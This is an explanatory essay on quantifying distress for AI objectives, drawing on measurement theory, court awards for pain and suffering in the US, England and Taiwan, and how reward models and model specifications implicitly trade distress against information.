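# Can distress and other non-monetary harms be quantified for AI objectives?

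## What does it mean to put a number on distress?

Distress is unpleasant mental experience, such as fear, grief or humiliation, whether or not it amounts to a diagnosable disorder. It is one kind of non-monetary harm, meaning a harm that is not itself a loss of money. Courts have long put a price on such harms when awarding compensation, and health economists and governments have built numerical scales that compare mental suffering with physical illness and death. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem. A system that advises people or makes decisions about them can cause distress, and reducing that distress often means giving up some money, time, health or information. The developer has to decide, openly or by default, how much the distress counts.

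On a Friday evening, a patient pastes a test result that could point to cancer into a health chatbot and asks what it means. The chatbot can name cancer in its first sentence, or it can explain that the result needs a follow-up and leave the word to the doctor. Naming cancer gives the patient the information they asked for and may get them to a scan sooner, but leaving it out may spare them a weekend of fear. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a systematic review, describes a woman who saw an abnormal result on a weekend, thought she had cancer, and got no reassurance until she reached her doctor on the next business day. Similar situations with chatbots must be common by now. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each week, and its first example is understanding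 a lab result.

US medical centers have generally released test results online immediately since a federal rule took effect in April 2021, so there is good evidence on how patients feel about prompt, unfiltered results. *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results* (Suresh, Steitz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13,898 patients at one Tennessee medical center who had recently viewed results. While waiting, 28% had felt at least somewhat worried. After looking, 4.6% felt more worried than before, and the odds of increased worry were about one and a half times as high for patients who had taken a test that could diagnose cancer. Yet 88% of all patients surveyed planned to look at their next results immediately, as did almost 80% of those whose worry had increased. An earlier survey of 8,139 patients, *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* (Steitz,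 Turer and colleagues, 2023), found 96% in favor of immediate release. Most patients seem to prefer knowing, but they were judging a portal that displays a number, whereas a chatbot also chooses how to word the result.

Chatbots can cause distress by being insensitive or by being too cautious. Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, rated twelve medical conversations with now-old models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). They found potentially alarming diagnoses delivered with no attention to their emotional effect. Some models were "sorry to hear" about the first complaint but offered no such words when the distressing information came later. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), a position paper on health answers, warns that advice to keep checking for symptoms of an unlikely illness can itself heighten anxiety.

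### Measuring, valuing and adding up

Putting a number on distress in a case like this takes three steps, which people often treat as one. Measuring means finding out how bad the experience is, for instance with a questionnaire. Valuing means setting an exchange rate between distress and other things, such as how many days of delay or how many dollars a decision-maker treats as equal to a given amount of distress. Adding up means combining the results across people, which the developer has to do because the chatbot follows one policy for everybody.

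A method can measure distress well without showing how to weigh it against other harms. Suppose a well-tested questionnaire scores distress from 0 to 10, and two patients, Maria and Tom, would each score 7 after the blunt report and 4 after the gentle one. After the gentle report, though, either of them would book the follow-up scan two days later than after the blunt one. The questionnaire has measured their distress, but the scores alone don't establish which report is better, because they don't show whether three points of distress are worse than two days of delay.

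So the developer asks them. Maria would accept at most one day's delay to avoid the three points, and Tom would accept five. Valuing has now worked as well, for each of them separately. Maria is better off with the blunt report and Tom with the gentle one, but the chatbot cannot tell in advance which kind of patient it has. Counted in days, the gentle report leaves Maria one day worse off and Tom three days better off, so the gentle report is better overall. Suppose Maria would pay $100 to avoid a day of delay, while Tom, who has less money, would pay $10. Counted in dollars, the gentle report leaves Maria $100 worse off and Tom $30 better off, so the blunt report is better overall. Their preferences are the same in both calculations, but the total depends on whether a day or a dollar should count equally for everyone, which is an ethical question the developer cannot settle with better questionnaires.

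The survey by Suresh and colleagues goes little further than the first step. It recorded worry in ordered categories, using unvalidated questions, and did not value the worry against anything else. The patients' plans give a hint of valuation, since someone who felt worse after looking but would still look again apparently rates the information above the added worry, though by how much is unknown. Some philosophers doubt that the second step, valuation, is possible, because they regard distress and money as incommensurable. *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Euclid used this term for magnitudes that have no common measure.

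### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Whether a number can be used in the later steps depends on the kind of scale it comes from. The standard classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A British scientific committee had debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation, without agreeing. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) asked a more tractable question, which was how one could change the numbers on a scale without losing the information in them. This gives three types of scale, apart from nominal scales, where numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts.

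| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Familiar example | What a distress score of this type would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any relabeling that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | "Worse than"; medians |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Averages; comparing the sizes of changes |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | "Twice as bad"; totals over different numbers of people or days |

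*On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) gives the general rule that a conclusion follows from the numbers only if it stays true under every permitted change of scale. For example, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees.

Averaging needs an interval scale, as Larroulet Philippi shows with two groups of minerals. To apply the same numbers to patients, suppose three patients score 2, 3 and 4 after a blunt report, and three others each score 3 after a gentle one. Both groups average 3. But if the scale is only ordinal, levels 2, 3 and 4 could equally be labeled 4, 8 and 16. The blunt group would then average 9.3 and the gentle group 8, so the tie depended on the labels. The one exception is when the share of patients above each level is at least as large in the blunt group as in the gentle group, and larger for some level.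 The blunt group then has the higher average under any labels that keep the order.

Summing distress levels can require a scale with a true zero, where zero means no distress. Two days at level 3 and one day at level 6 both total 6. On an interval scale the zero is arbitrary, so adding 2 to every level is harmless, but the totals become 10 and 8. This isn't a problem when comparing equal numbers of people and days, because the same amount is added to both sides. Summing changes in distress instead of levels also avoids the problem, because "no change" is a true zero even where "no distress" is hard to define.

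Trading distress against money at a fixed rate, such as $50 a point, requires at least an interval scale, where every point is the same size. With ordinal categories, a developer could still price each step separately, such as the step from "a little worried" to "very worried", but the information about the size of each step would then come from the prices.

Most distress questionnaires look ordinal, but researchers average their scores anyway. Stevens conceded that this "illegal" practice often leads to fruitful results, but warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between scale points are unequal. Larroulet Philippi considers the choice between ordinal and interval too crude. A researcher who knows that no step is three times as large as any other knows much more than the order of the scale points, though less than an interval scale requires.

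*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) examines how evenly people space the steps of a life satisfaction scale. For the paper's June 2026 revision, people in the US and UK placed the points of a 0 to 10 scale along a line, at the distances they had in mind when answering. On an index where 0 means perfectly even spacing and 1 means that a single gap takes up the whole scale, the average was about 0.17, a mild departure from even spacing. Yet when Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 73 published well-being papers, they found that for about a quarter of the results, some plausible respacing reversed the direction. When they allowed any spacing at all, the share rose to about 60%. Relative sizes were even more sensitive to spacing. The implied trade-off between unemployment and income shifted substantially even under plausible spacings, and a developer weighing distress against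 another good would want this kind of trade-off from the data. These tests don't address whether the question captures the right experience or whether one person's 6 matches another's.

### Compensating a victim and allocating a budget

Two traditions have quantified distress on a large scale. In the first, a court decides how much a wrongdoer must pay for a past injury to a particular person. The part of the award that covers non-monetary harm is called pain-and-suffering damages. American lawyers also call it non-economic damages, and in England it makes up a large part of general damages. It is mainly meant to compensate the victim, as far as money can, for what the injury took away. The court does not have to consider what else the money could have bought.

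The second tradition deals with future effects, usually on many people who can't yet be identified. A health service with a limited budget needs a common unit to compare the good a pound does when spent on treating depression or on replacing hips. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), calculated by multiplying years of life by a health value, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. A newer unit, the well-being year (WELLBY), is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year. Well-being scales now inform government policy too. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite the UK Treasury's 2021 Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending.

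The difference in purpose affects which errors matter. If a health scale overstated the benefit of every treatment by the same factor, the ranking of treatments by benefit per pound would stay the same, but a court that doubled all its awards would double what defendants pay. A health scale that undervalued only mental suffering would misdirect the whole budget, because all treatments are funded from the same money, whereas a court that undervalued humiliation could still get the award for a broken leg right. The sum that fairly compensates for a harm also need not equal the sum worth spending to prevent it. A chatbot's policy on worrying results is set in advance for many strangers, so in this respect it resembles the health budget. If the chatbot's mistake has already made a patient suffer and the patient wants redress, someone must decide what compensation is fair, as a court does.

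### What an AI objective is

An AI objective is whatever a system is trained or instructed to achieve. It can be a numerical reward, a constraint or a written principle, and many systems combine these.

A reward is a number that scores what an AI system does, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the score falls by one amount for each point of distress and by another for each day of delay, those amounts determine how many days of delay count as much as one point of distress. Developers often derive the scores from people's choices between two responses. These choices are ordinal, meaning they show which response someone prefers but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method using only such choices can always find the model the developer would most prefer. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical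 error, worth 100 units, and another improves the style of two other answers, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, and the choices don't show that it is the worse model.

To address this, Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay for each improvement and collected more than 25,000 judgments. This is a way to value improvements, if one accepts hypothetical payments as a guide. It doesn't show how to add up values across people, because Whitfill and Slocum treat the objective as the preference of a single party, the developer.

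A constraint is a limit that the system must respect no matter what it could gain by crossing it, such as "Never mention a possible cancer without explaining the next step." It sets no explicit exchange rate between distress and other goals, and it can rely on simpler measurement. A rule that no patient should end up above a certain level of distress needs only an ordinal scale, although a cap on average distress needs an interval scale.

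A written principle is guidance in ordinary language that developers use to train and instruct a model. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, lists following users' preferences, obeying the law and doing what is ethical as plausible candidates that may conflict. Developers can handle such conflicts by ranking the instructions. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, "root" rules override anything a developer or user asks for, while even hints from the context can override "guidelines". The root rules work much like constraints. A ranking like this needs no exchange rate between levels, because the higher instruction prevails however much the lower one would have achieved.

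Ranking helps less when the considerations are at the same level, as candor and kindness might be for the patient with the worrying result. For some gray areas, OpenAI provides factors to balance and worked examples, but no formula. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a more capable model would still need this guidance, since "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" on ethics and values. A chatbot that follows a principle such as "be honest and considerate" still has to choose its first sentence on Friday evening, and over many such conversations its choices will amount to an exchange rate between fear and information, even if nobody at the company wrote one down.

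## How do courts turn pain and suffering into money?

Courts have to put a monetary value on suffering openly, because they must state a sum when they award damages for it. In the United States, juries usually choose that sum with almost no guidance on amounts. English judges start from published ranges, and the government has fixed the amounts for minor whiplash injuries in advance.

### Juries in the United States

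A plaintiff can use paperwork to prove medical bills and lost wages, but not the dollar value of pain. Avraham (2006), in *Putting a Price on Pain-and-Suffering Damages*, quotes a standard instruction in which judges tell jurors that they have no objective guidelines and can rely only on their "collective enlightened conscience." Jurors are told to consider how severe the pain is, how long it will probably last and how certain it is to continue, and not to let sympathy sway them unduly. They may also watch a video of a day in the plaintiff's life. They learn a lot about how bad the injury is but almost nothing about how many dollars that much suffering is worth. Yet pain-and-suffering damages make up about half of the total award in some kinds of injury case.

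Courts usually don't let jurors hear what other juries awarded for similar injuries, so each jury decides for itself how much money pain and suffering is worth. Research has rejected the idea that awards are entirely random, though many people regard them as a lottery.

To give jurors a firmer basis for an award, some lawyers have asked them to estimate how much the plaintiff would have demanded beforehand to accept the injury for certain. Others have used the "golden rule" argument, which asks jurors how much they themselves would want if they had to go through the plaintiff's suffering. Courts have generally barred both. In an experiment that Avraham cites, jurors who imagined themselves as the plaintiff roughly doubled their awards. The higher awards aren't necessarily wrong, but asking what someone would accept beforehand for an injury is different from asking what would compensate them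 after it, and for the worst injuries many people would refuse any sum.

Some courts allow the per diem method, in which jurors put a price on one day of suffering and multiply it by the number of days. For a plaintiff with chronic pain who can expect to live another 40 years, a rate of $50 a day gives an award of 50 × 365 × 40, or $730,000. If the plaintiff's lawyer instead suggests $5 for each of 16 waking hours, the daily rate is $80 and the award is $1,168,000. Both rates sound modest, and neither comes from evidence about the pain. The multiplication also treats every day as equally bad, so jurors who expect the plaintiff to get used to the pain would need a lower rate for later years.

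After the verdict, a judge who finds that the award "shocks the conscience" can order a new trial unless the plaintiff accepts less. This doctrine is called remittitur, and almost no plaintiffs choose the new trial. New York uses a less demanding standard, and its appeal courts can correct awards that are too small or too large. Judges may know what plaintiffs in similar cases received, so that comparison can affect the final sum even though jurors could not make it.

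Legislatures have also capped awards. California limited non-economic damages against a doctor for nonfatal malpractice to $250,000 from 1975 until 2023, when a new law began raising the cap. The 2026 cap of $470,000 would cut a $730,000 award by $260,000 and leave a $200,000 award unchanged. The cap makes the largest awards more predictable by reducing compensation for the patients juries consider worst hurt.

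Avraham would instead multiply the plaintiff's medical costs by a figure that depends on age, and let the jury depart from the result when fairness requires it. This method would be cheap to run, and its awards would be easy to predict. However, it assumes that suffering rises with the cost of treatment. A plaintiff who was severely humiliated but never saw a doctor would start with an award of zero.

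### Judges and brackets in England

In England, the Court of Appeal held in Ward v James (1966) that a judge rather than a jury should almost always try a personal injury case, because juries could not make awards uniform or predictable. Judges now start from the Judicial College Guidelines, a non-binding book of award ranges for different injuries. A working party of judges and barristers prepares the book (Temple Garden Chambers, *Publication of the 18th edition of the Judicial College Guidelines*, 2026).

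The chapter on psychiatric injury has separate brackets for psychiatric damage generally, for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and for the effects of sexual or physical abuse. These are the ranges in the 18th edition, which came out in April 2026:

| Grade | Psychiatric damage generally (estimate) | PTSD (estimate) | Sexual or physical abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | £72,000–£153,000 | £79,000–£133,000 | £129,920–£197,440 |
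| Moderately severe | £25,000–£72,000 | £31,000–£79,000 | £59,450–£129,920 |
| Moderate | £7,700–£25,000 | £11,000–£31,000 | £27,170–£59,450 |
| Less severe | £2,000–£7,700 | £5,200–£11,000 | £12,850–£27,170 |

The abuse figures are as published in Keoghs' *Damages in abuse claims* (2026). The other two columns are estimates that raise the 2024 edition's brackets by 8.26%, the new edition's general increase. In the 2024 edition, the PTSD brackets ran from £4,820 to £122,850.

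To choose a grade, the judge considers how well the person copes with life, education and work, and how the injury has affected their relationships. The other factors listed in Doughty Street Chambers' *Stress at Work Seminar* (2024) are whether treatment would succeed, future vulnerability, the prognosis, and whether the person has sought medical help. None of these factors directly measures how bad the person feels, so someone who keeps working and hides great distress from their family could end up in a low grade.

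The Guidelines also contain a rough exchange rate between mental and physical injury. The 18th edition's bracket for tetraplegia, paralysis of all four limbs, is £428,850 to £533,720. The bracket for the most severe psychiatric damage outside the abuse category is about a third as high.

These amounts come from earlier cases. Scott (2026), in *Judicial College Guidelines (18th Edition)*, calls the book "a distillation of decided cases." For each new edition, the editors raise the amounts in line with the Retail Prices Index (RPI), which rose 8.26% between August 2023 and August 2025, from 376.6 to 407.7. The choice of index is open to dispute because the RPI tends to rise about one percentage point a year faster than the main alternative, the Consumer Prices Index. Over ten years, using the RPI would make awards about 10% higher. The editors have left the choice to the courts.

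Judges start from brackets based on earlier awards, which keeps new awards consistent with old ones, but nothing in this process checks the amounts against suffering. A few cases can also change the figures for a whole category. In 2022, the top figure for abuse was £120,000, slightly above the £115,730 for psychiatric damage generally, according to 12KBW, a set of barristers' chambers. Two years later it rose by more than 52%, to £183,050. Keoghs' *JC Guidelines in relation to sexual abuse claims* quotes the editors as attributing the rise to a "small cluster of decisions" on sexual abuse. The new figures may well be fairer than the old ones.

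### Two judgments from 2026

*ABC & Anor v XYZ* (Ritchie, 2026) shows how a judge gets from a bracket to a single figure. The claimant's former partner had assaulted, stalked and threatened her for more than a decade. She had PTSD and obsessive compulsive disorder, and had barely worked since 2014.

Her injuries could have fitted any of the three categories, but the judge found abuse the closest match. He graded her case severe because the abuse and its psychiatric effects had both been severe and long-lasting. He adjusted the 2024 bracket for inflation, to between £116,000 and £194,000, and looked at comparable past awards. A woman who developed severe PTSD after a rape at knifepoint had received about £124,700 in today's money. Another, whose father had abused her for years and who had been admitted to psychiatric hospitals 47 times, had received about £138,800. The judge considered the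 second woman's suffering worse than the claimant's and noted that the claimant was likely to improve with treatment. The claimant's lawyer asked for £130,000, and the judge awarded £125,000. Her young son, whose father had tried to kidnap him, received £30,000 (Solicitors Journal, *ABC & Anor v XYZ*).

Most of this reasoning is ordinal. The judge decided which cases were worse than others and took the money scale from earlier awards. Such comparisons can narrow the range, but they cannot show that £125,000 is right and £130,000 is too much. The award's grade also depends on which edition is used. The judge heard the case in March and used the 2024 edition, but the 18th edition came out six days before the judgment. Its severe bracket for abuse starts at £129,920, so £125,000 would now fall in the grade below.

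EWJ v TVP was one of the first cases under the new edition. The claimant had suffered serious sexual abuse in childhood and had lived with complex PTSD for decades, according to *Megan Griffiths secures £160,000 assessment of general damages for psychiatric injury*, an account from 12KBW, the chambers of the claimant's barrister. The court awarded £160,000 in general damages, made up of £135,000 for psychiatric injury and £25,000 for injury to feelings and aggravated damages. Aggravated damages compensate for the further hurt caused by the defendant's behaviour.

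Distress and illness overlap, so the £25,000 can't be read as the value of one and the £135,000 as the value of the other. Clyde & Co's *EWJ v TVP* points out that the abuse brackets generally include injury to feelings, so a separate award for it could compensate the same harm twice. Some courts have made a single award and others have made two. In both of these 2026 cases the defendant did not attend the hearing, so nobody argued for a lower figure.

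### A fixed price for minor distress

Judges have no such discretion over most minor whiplash injuries, the neck and back strains that people often get in car accidents. In England and Wales, regulations set a fixed sum for those that last up to two years. The claimant gets slightly more if they also have a minor psychological injury, such as mild anxiety about travel or occasional loss of sleep. Ministry of Justice's *The whiplash tariff and guidance on minor psychological injuries* (2025) gives the sums for accidents since 31 May 2025, from which the last column follows by subtraction:

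| Duration of the whiplash | Whiplash only | With minor psychological injury | Extra for the psychological injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | £275 | £300 | £25 |
| 3 to 6 months | £565 | £595 | £30 |
| 6 to 9 months | £965 | £1,025 | £60 |
| 9 to 12 months | £1,510 | £1,595 | £85 |
| 12 to 15 months | £2,335 | £2,435 | £100 |
| 15 to 18 months | £3,445 | £3,550 | £105 |
| 18 to 24 months | £4,830 | £4,975 | £145 |

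The tariff's payment for distress depends only on how long the whiplash lasts. If one driver's neck recovers in ten weeks but the fear of driving lasts a year, the fear adds £25. If another driver's neck hurts for 20 months but the fear fades after a few weeks, the fear adds £145. The tariff is cheap to apply and treats everyone with the same prognosis alike, but it does so by ignoring how long the distress lasted and how bad it was.

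Awards under the tariff are also much lower than under the Guidelines. Scott gives the bracket for a 17-month back injury outside the tariff as £5,750 to £10,420, while the award for a whiplash injury of the same length is £3,445. The difference comes from the legal category, so a designer who used either figure as the value of 17 months of pain would also be adopting that legal classification.

### Which distress counts at all

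English negligence law compensates only some distress. People with a physical injury can recover money for the suffering that goes with it, but those with only a mental injury must normally have a recognized psychiatric illness. For example, someone who suffers only shock or travel anxiety after a car accident gets no compensation.

It can be hard to tell whether a person has a psychiatric injury or only distress. In *Kawsar v MPS* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), a former police officer sued over her treatment at work. Under English law she had to show an injury to her health, because stress is unavoidable in many jobs and employers can usually assume that staff will cope with it. One psychiatrist diagnosed complex PTSD and depression. The other found no disorder, only intermittent distress and poor ways of handling stress that came from her childhood. They also disagreed about whether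 an overdose was a symptom. The judge preferred the first psychiatrist's view, mainly because four psychiatrists who had seen the officer at the time had reached much the same diagnosis.

Both experts accepted that the officer had been distressed, but they disagreed about whether the distress amounted to a diagnosable psychiatric illness. English negligence law awards nothing for distress without such a diagnosis, and at least about £2,000 with one. Requiring a diagnosis gives courts evidence they can test and keeps out a great many small claims, but it also leaves some real suffering uncompensated.

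In discrimination cases, however, an employment tribunal can compensate a worker for injury to feelings without any diagnosis, using three ranges called the Vento bands, named after an earlier case. Clarke and Walker (2026), in *Vento bands presidential guidance April 2026 addendum*, set them at £1,300 to £12,600 for less serious cases, £12,600 to £37,700 for the middle band and £37,700 to £62,900 for the most serious. A worker in the middle band can receive more for hurt feelings than an accident victim receives for PTSD in the "less severe" grade. The law firm Browne Jacobson asked in 2022 whether the two scales were still consistent with each other, and noted that awards for injury to feelings are not supposed to punish the employer.

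Tribunals also have to separate distress caused by the discrimination from distress with other causes. In the Employment Tribunal case *CX v Secretary of State for Justice*, the claimant had a long history of depression and had made a series of complaints, only some of which succeeded. A psychiatrist attributed about 10% of the decline in the claimant's mental health to each complaint, but said there was "no scientific means" of working this out.

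The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also covers distress that falls short of illness. People can claim compensation for "non-material damage" when an organization breaks the regulation's rules on personal data. In the leading case, Österreichische Post (2023), the Austrian postal company had used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies. A man it had linked to a party said he felt upset and exposed, and he claimed €1,000. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that claimants must show actual damage, not just a breach, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. National courts decide how much to award.

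The amounts are often small. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be enough for a Facebook user who had merely lost control of personal data in a leak. Two months later, the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay a man €400 for sending his IP address to the United States, under similar rules for EU institutions. Small sums can still give a company a strong incentive to protect data when a breach affects many people. If a million users each won €100, the company would owe €100 million.

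The EU has kept a medical threshold for psychological harm caused by defective products. Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers "medically recognised" damage to psychological health, which its preamble describes as medically certified damage that affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. National law determines whether the victim can also recover money for the resulting suffering. A patient who developed certified depression because of a defective health chatbot might have a claim, but one who only spent a weekend afraid of cancer would not, even if a million others had the same experience.

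## Are court awards consistent, and do they track suffering?

Court awards would be a good source of values for distress if courts gave similar sums for similar suffering and larger sums for worse suffering. Researchers can check consistency by comparing awards for similar injuries. It is harder to check whether awards track suffering, because court records rarely include a measure of it. Most studies use the severity of the injury, or the cost of treating it, as a stand-in.

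### How much the severity of an injury explains

In one of the most influential American studies, published in 1989, Randall Bovbjerg, Frank Sloan and James Blumstein took jury awards from Florida and Kansas City and graded each injury on a nine-point severity scale that insurers use for malpractice claims. Severity was the best single predictor of the award and explained about 40% of the variation. Adding age and other observable factors raised the share to 60%, according to Blumstein's *Making the System Work Better* (2005).

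Juries gave more for worse injuries on average, but their awards for injuries of the same grade varied enormously. For the most serious permanent injuries, Avraham reports awards from about $147,000 to $18.1 million, a ratio of more than 120 to 1.

Some of this spread is reasonable. Deafness and the loss of a kidney have the same grade on the insurers' scale, but jurors may well think one is worse than the other. A 20-year-old with a permanent injury may have 60 years of pain ahead, and a 60-year-old only 20. Differences in income and medical costs also account for part of the spread.

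The scale has a more serious flaw as a measure of distress. Its lowest grade is "emotional only", with fright as the example, and the next covers cuts, bruises and minor scars, so someone with lasting terror but no physical injury would rank below someone with a bruise. Even a perfect match between awards and this scale would mainly show that juries respond to bodily damage. Avraham cites one study in which people's own judgments of overall severity predicted awards better than the insurers' grades did, so jurors probably consider some things the scale leaves out.

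### Judges in Taiwan

Judges without guidelines also award more for worse injuries. *Pain and Suffering Damages in Personal Injury Cases* (Chang, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 323 awards that Taiwanese judges made between 2008 and 2012, most after car accidents. Taiwan had no juries and no table of amounts, and its judges rarely explained how they reached a figure.

The statistical model explained 58% of the variation in awards. If two cases were otherwise alike but one plaintiff had twice the medical costs, that plaintiff's award was about 20% higher. A serious injury, such as the loss of sight in one eye, raised the award by more than half. Neither the plaintiff's income nor non-medical losses, such as damage to a car, made a detectable difference.

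Awards also rose with the amount the plaintiff asked for. A request twice as large went with an award about 36% higher, after allowing for severity and medical costs. One possible reason is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have seen, even if it carries no useful information. But plaintiffs who asked for more may also have suffered more in ways the records don't show. Chang and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

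Judges also set higher damages for pain and suffering when the plaintiff was partly to blame for the accident. Taiwanese judges first set the damages and then reduce them by the plaintiff's share of the blame. Before that reduction, plaintiffs who were half to blame received about a third more than similar plaintiffs who were blameless. Some experienced judges suggested to Chang and colleagues that other judges raise the award out of compassion, to soften the reduction. If they are right, part of the award does not reflect how much the plaintiff suffered.

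### Suffering and financial loss

Researchers can also look for a pattern by comparing non-economic damages with economic damages, which cover losses such as medical bills and wages. Chang and colleagues did this for their own data and for American trials that ended in 2005. The third column below shows their regression results converted into the effect of doubling the economic damages.

| Who decided, and type of case | Awards | Rise in non-economic damages when economic damages double | Variation explained |
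|---|---|---|---|
| US juries, car accidents | 533 | 89% | 52% |
| US judges, car accidents | 21 | 93% | 81% |
| Taiwanese judges, car accidents | 292 | 28% | 46% |
| US juries, malpractice | 81 | 20% | 11% |
| Taiwanese judges, malpractice | 27 | 23% | 49% |

American judges and juries treated car accidents similarly, though the sample of judges is small. In 81 American malpractice trials, economic losses explained very little of the non-economic damages, perhaps partly because damages caps affected 33 of the trials. *An Exploration of "Non-Economic" Damages in Civil Jury Awards* (Kritzer et al., 2014) found that California's cap weakened the link between economic and non-economic damages.

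Kritzer and colleagues also found that the ratio of non-economic to economic damages tends to fall as economic damages rise. Sloan and Van Wert (1991), in *Cost and Compensation of Injuries in Medical Malpractice*, cite several studies of total compensation with a similar pattern, in which a 1% larger loss raised compensation by far less than 1%. They warn that errors in the recorded losses could produce part of this result, since a recording error would not change what the plaintiff received.

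A falling ratio isn't necessarily unfair. A surgeon with a broken wrist may lose 20 times as much in wages as a cleaner with the same injury, but won't be in 20 times as much pain.

### Why jurors can agree on severity and disagree on dollars

Hans (2014), in *What's It Worth?*, describes a model of jury awards that she developed with the psychologist Valerie Reyna. A juror first decides whether the defendant is liable and whether the plaintiff deserves any damages, and then whether the damages should be low, medium or high. The juror then looks for a number that feels that size. People find the early steps fairly easy because they involve only categories and rankings. For the last step they need a figure, perhaps one they heard during the trial or one that means something to them in everyday life.

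Two jurors can agree about how bad injuries are and still be far apart on money. Suppose both think injury B is three times as bad as injury A, and injury C is ten times as bad as A. Setting awards in proportion, one juror gives $20,000 for A, $60,000 for B and $200,000 for C, while the other gives $100,000, $300,000 and $1 million. They agree on the ratios, but the second juror's awards are five times as high. The evidence about the injuries can't settle who is right, because it doesn't establish a dollar value for injury A.

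Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein studied punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. They found that people largely agreed on how outrageous the defendants' conduct was, but made erratic dollar awards.

Jurors can base an award on something unrelated to the injury. In 1994, a jury awarded $2.7 million in punitive damages to a woman severely burned by McDonald's coffee. Her lawyer had suggested awarding one or two days of the company's coffee sales, and the award equaled two days' sales.

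Hans, Reyna and colleagues tested their model in an online experiment about a car accident. Participants chose a sum for pain and suffering after seeing an unrelated dollar figure. The figure affected awards more when it was the median income than when it was the cost of renovating a courtroom. Awards fell when the researchers suggested that the figure was large and rose when they suggested it was small.

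Changing the juror's point of view can have an even larger effect, as Edward McCaffery, Kahneman and Matthew Spitzer found when they had jurors imagine themselves as the plaintiff. Anyone who surveys the public about the value of distress also has to choose a point of view, and the survey answers can't show which one is correct.

Whether a large request raises the award can depend on how the request is framed. In *Time Is Money*, Campbell, Chao and Robertson (2017) showed 732 people a realistic trial on video and varied how the plaintiff's lawyer asked for money. Large lump-sum requests raised awards, as in earlier experiments. Per diem requests of a similar size did not, although many courts and scholars had expected them to. But they made jurors more likely to find for the plaintiff, which increased the average value of a case. Robertson (2017) suggests that thinking about suffering in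 units of time may have helped jurors understand that the injury was real.

### Should courts pay for suffering at all?

Some economists would abolish pain-and-suffering damages even if courts could set them consistently. Much of the debate is about whether the damages should deter careless behavior or insure victims, because the two aims can require very different amounts.

The argument from deterrence is that companies and doctors will take too little care unless they pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose a $60 safety feature would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury. The injury would cost the victim $40,000 in bills and lost wages and cause suffering valued at $60,000. The expected harm is $100, so the feature is worth its price. But a manufacturer that has to pay only for bills and lost wages would save just $40 by adding the feature, so it would leave it out. Paul Rubin replied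 that regulation and the risk to a company's reputation already encourage care. Avraham answers that most injured people never sue, so companies probably still face too little pressure.

Manufacturers pass the cost of damages on to customers, so every customer in effect buys an insurance policy with the product. George Priest, Alan Schwartz and Robert Cooter argued that well-informed customers would not choose a policy that covers suffering. Insurance takes money from people while they are well and gives it to them if they are injured. This makes sense when an extra dollar would do them more good after the injury, as it would if they had medical bills to pay. Pain doesn't necessarily make an extra dollar more useful, and a permanent coma would make it almost useless. These critics also point out that parents rarely insure their children's lives, although losing a child is one of the worst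 things that can happen to anyone.

Defenders of the damages reply that people may want this insurance but be unable to buy it, because an insurer can't easily check how much pain a customer is in. Many parents would also be ashamed to profit from a child's death. Some people do buy similar insurance. Patricia Danzon found that 57% of American workers had accident policies, which pay a fixed sum whatever the injury costs.

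Avraham (2005), in *Should Pain-and-Suffering Damages be Abolished from Tort Law?*, tested demand for pain-and-suffering insurance in two experiments. Participants considered six products that could cause injury, from $40 padding for roller skates to $800 car tires. They said how much extra they would pay for insurance against the financial losses and for insurance against the pain and suffering. In both experiments, 89% bought either both kinds or neither, and most offered exactly the same price for each.

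These results are evidence against the view that nobody wants insurance for suffering. But the choices were hypothetical, and people might also give identical prices if they hadn't thought much about how the two policies differed. Avraham acknowledges that the experiments don't show how much insurance people should have.

Anyone who wants to reuse court awards for another purpose needs to know what the awards were meant to achieve. The economist Kip Viscusi concluded that the right amount can range from zero, if the only aim is insurance, to the full value of preventing the injury. An organization deciding how much to spend on preventing distress needs the figure for prevention.

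### Do injured people adapt?

Jurors may expect a plaintiff's suffering to last longer than it will. Chang and colleagues summarize a theory that most victims' happiness recovers fully or partly within a few years. Sunstein argued that jurors tend to overlook this recovery and therefore award too much for some injuries.

The evidence that people fully regain their happiness after becoming disabled is weaker than its reputation suggests. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and colleagues asked 29 people paralyzed in accidents to rate their happiness from 0 to 5. They averaged 2.96, which is higher than most people would guess but clearly below the control group's 3.82. Later studies tracked people from before they became disabled to afterward. Richard Lucas found large drops in well-being and little recovery in German and British data. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, also using British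 data, estimated that people regained 30% to 50% of the well-being they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was.

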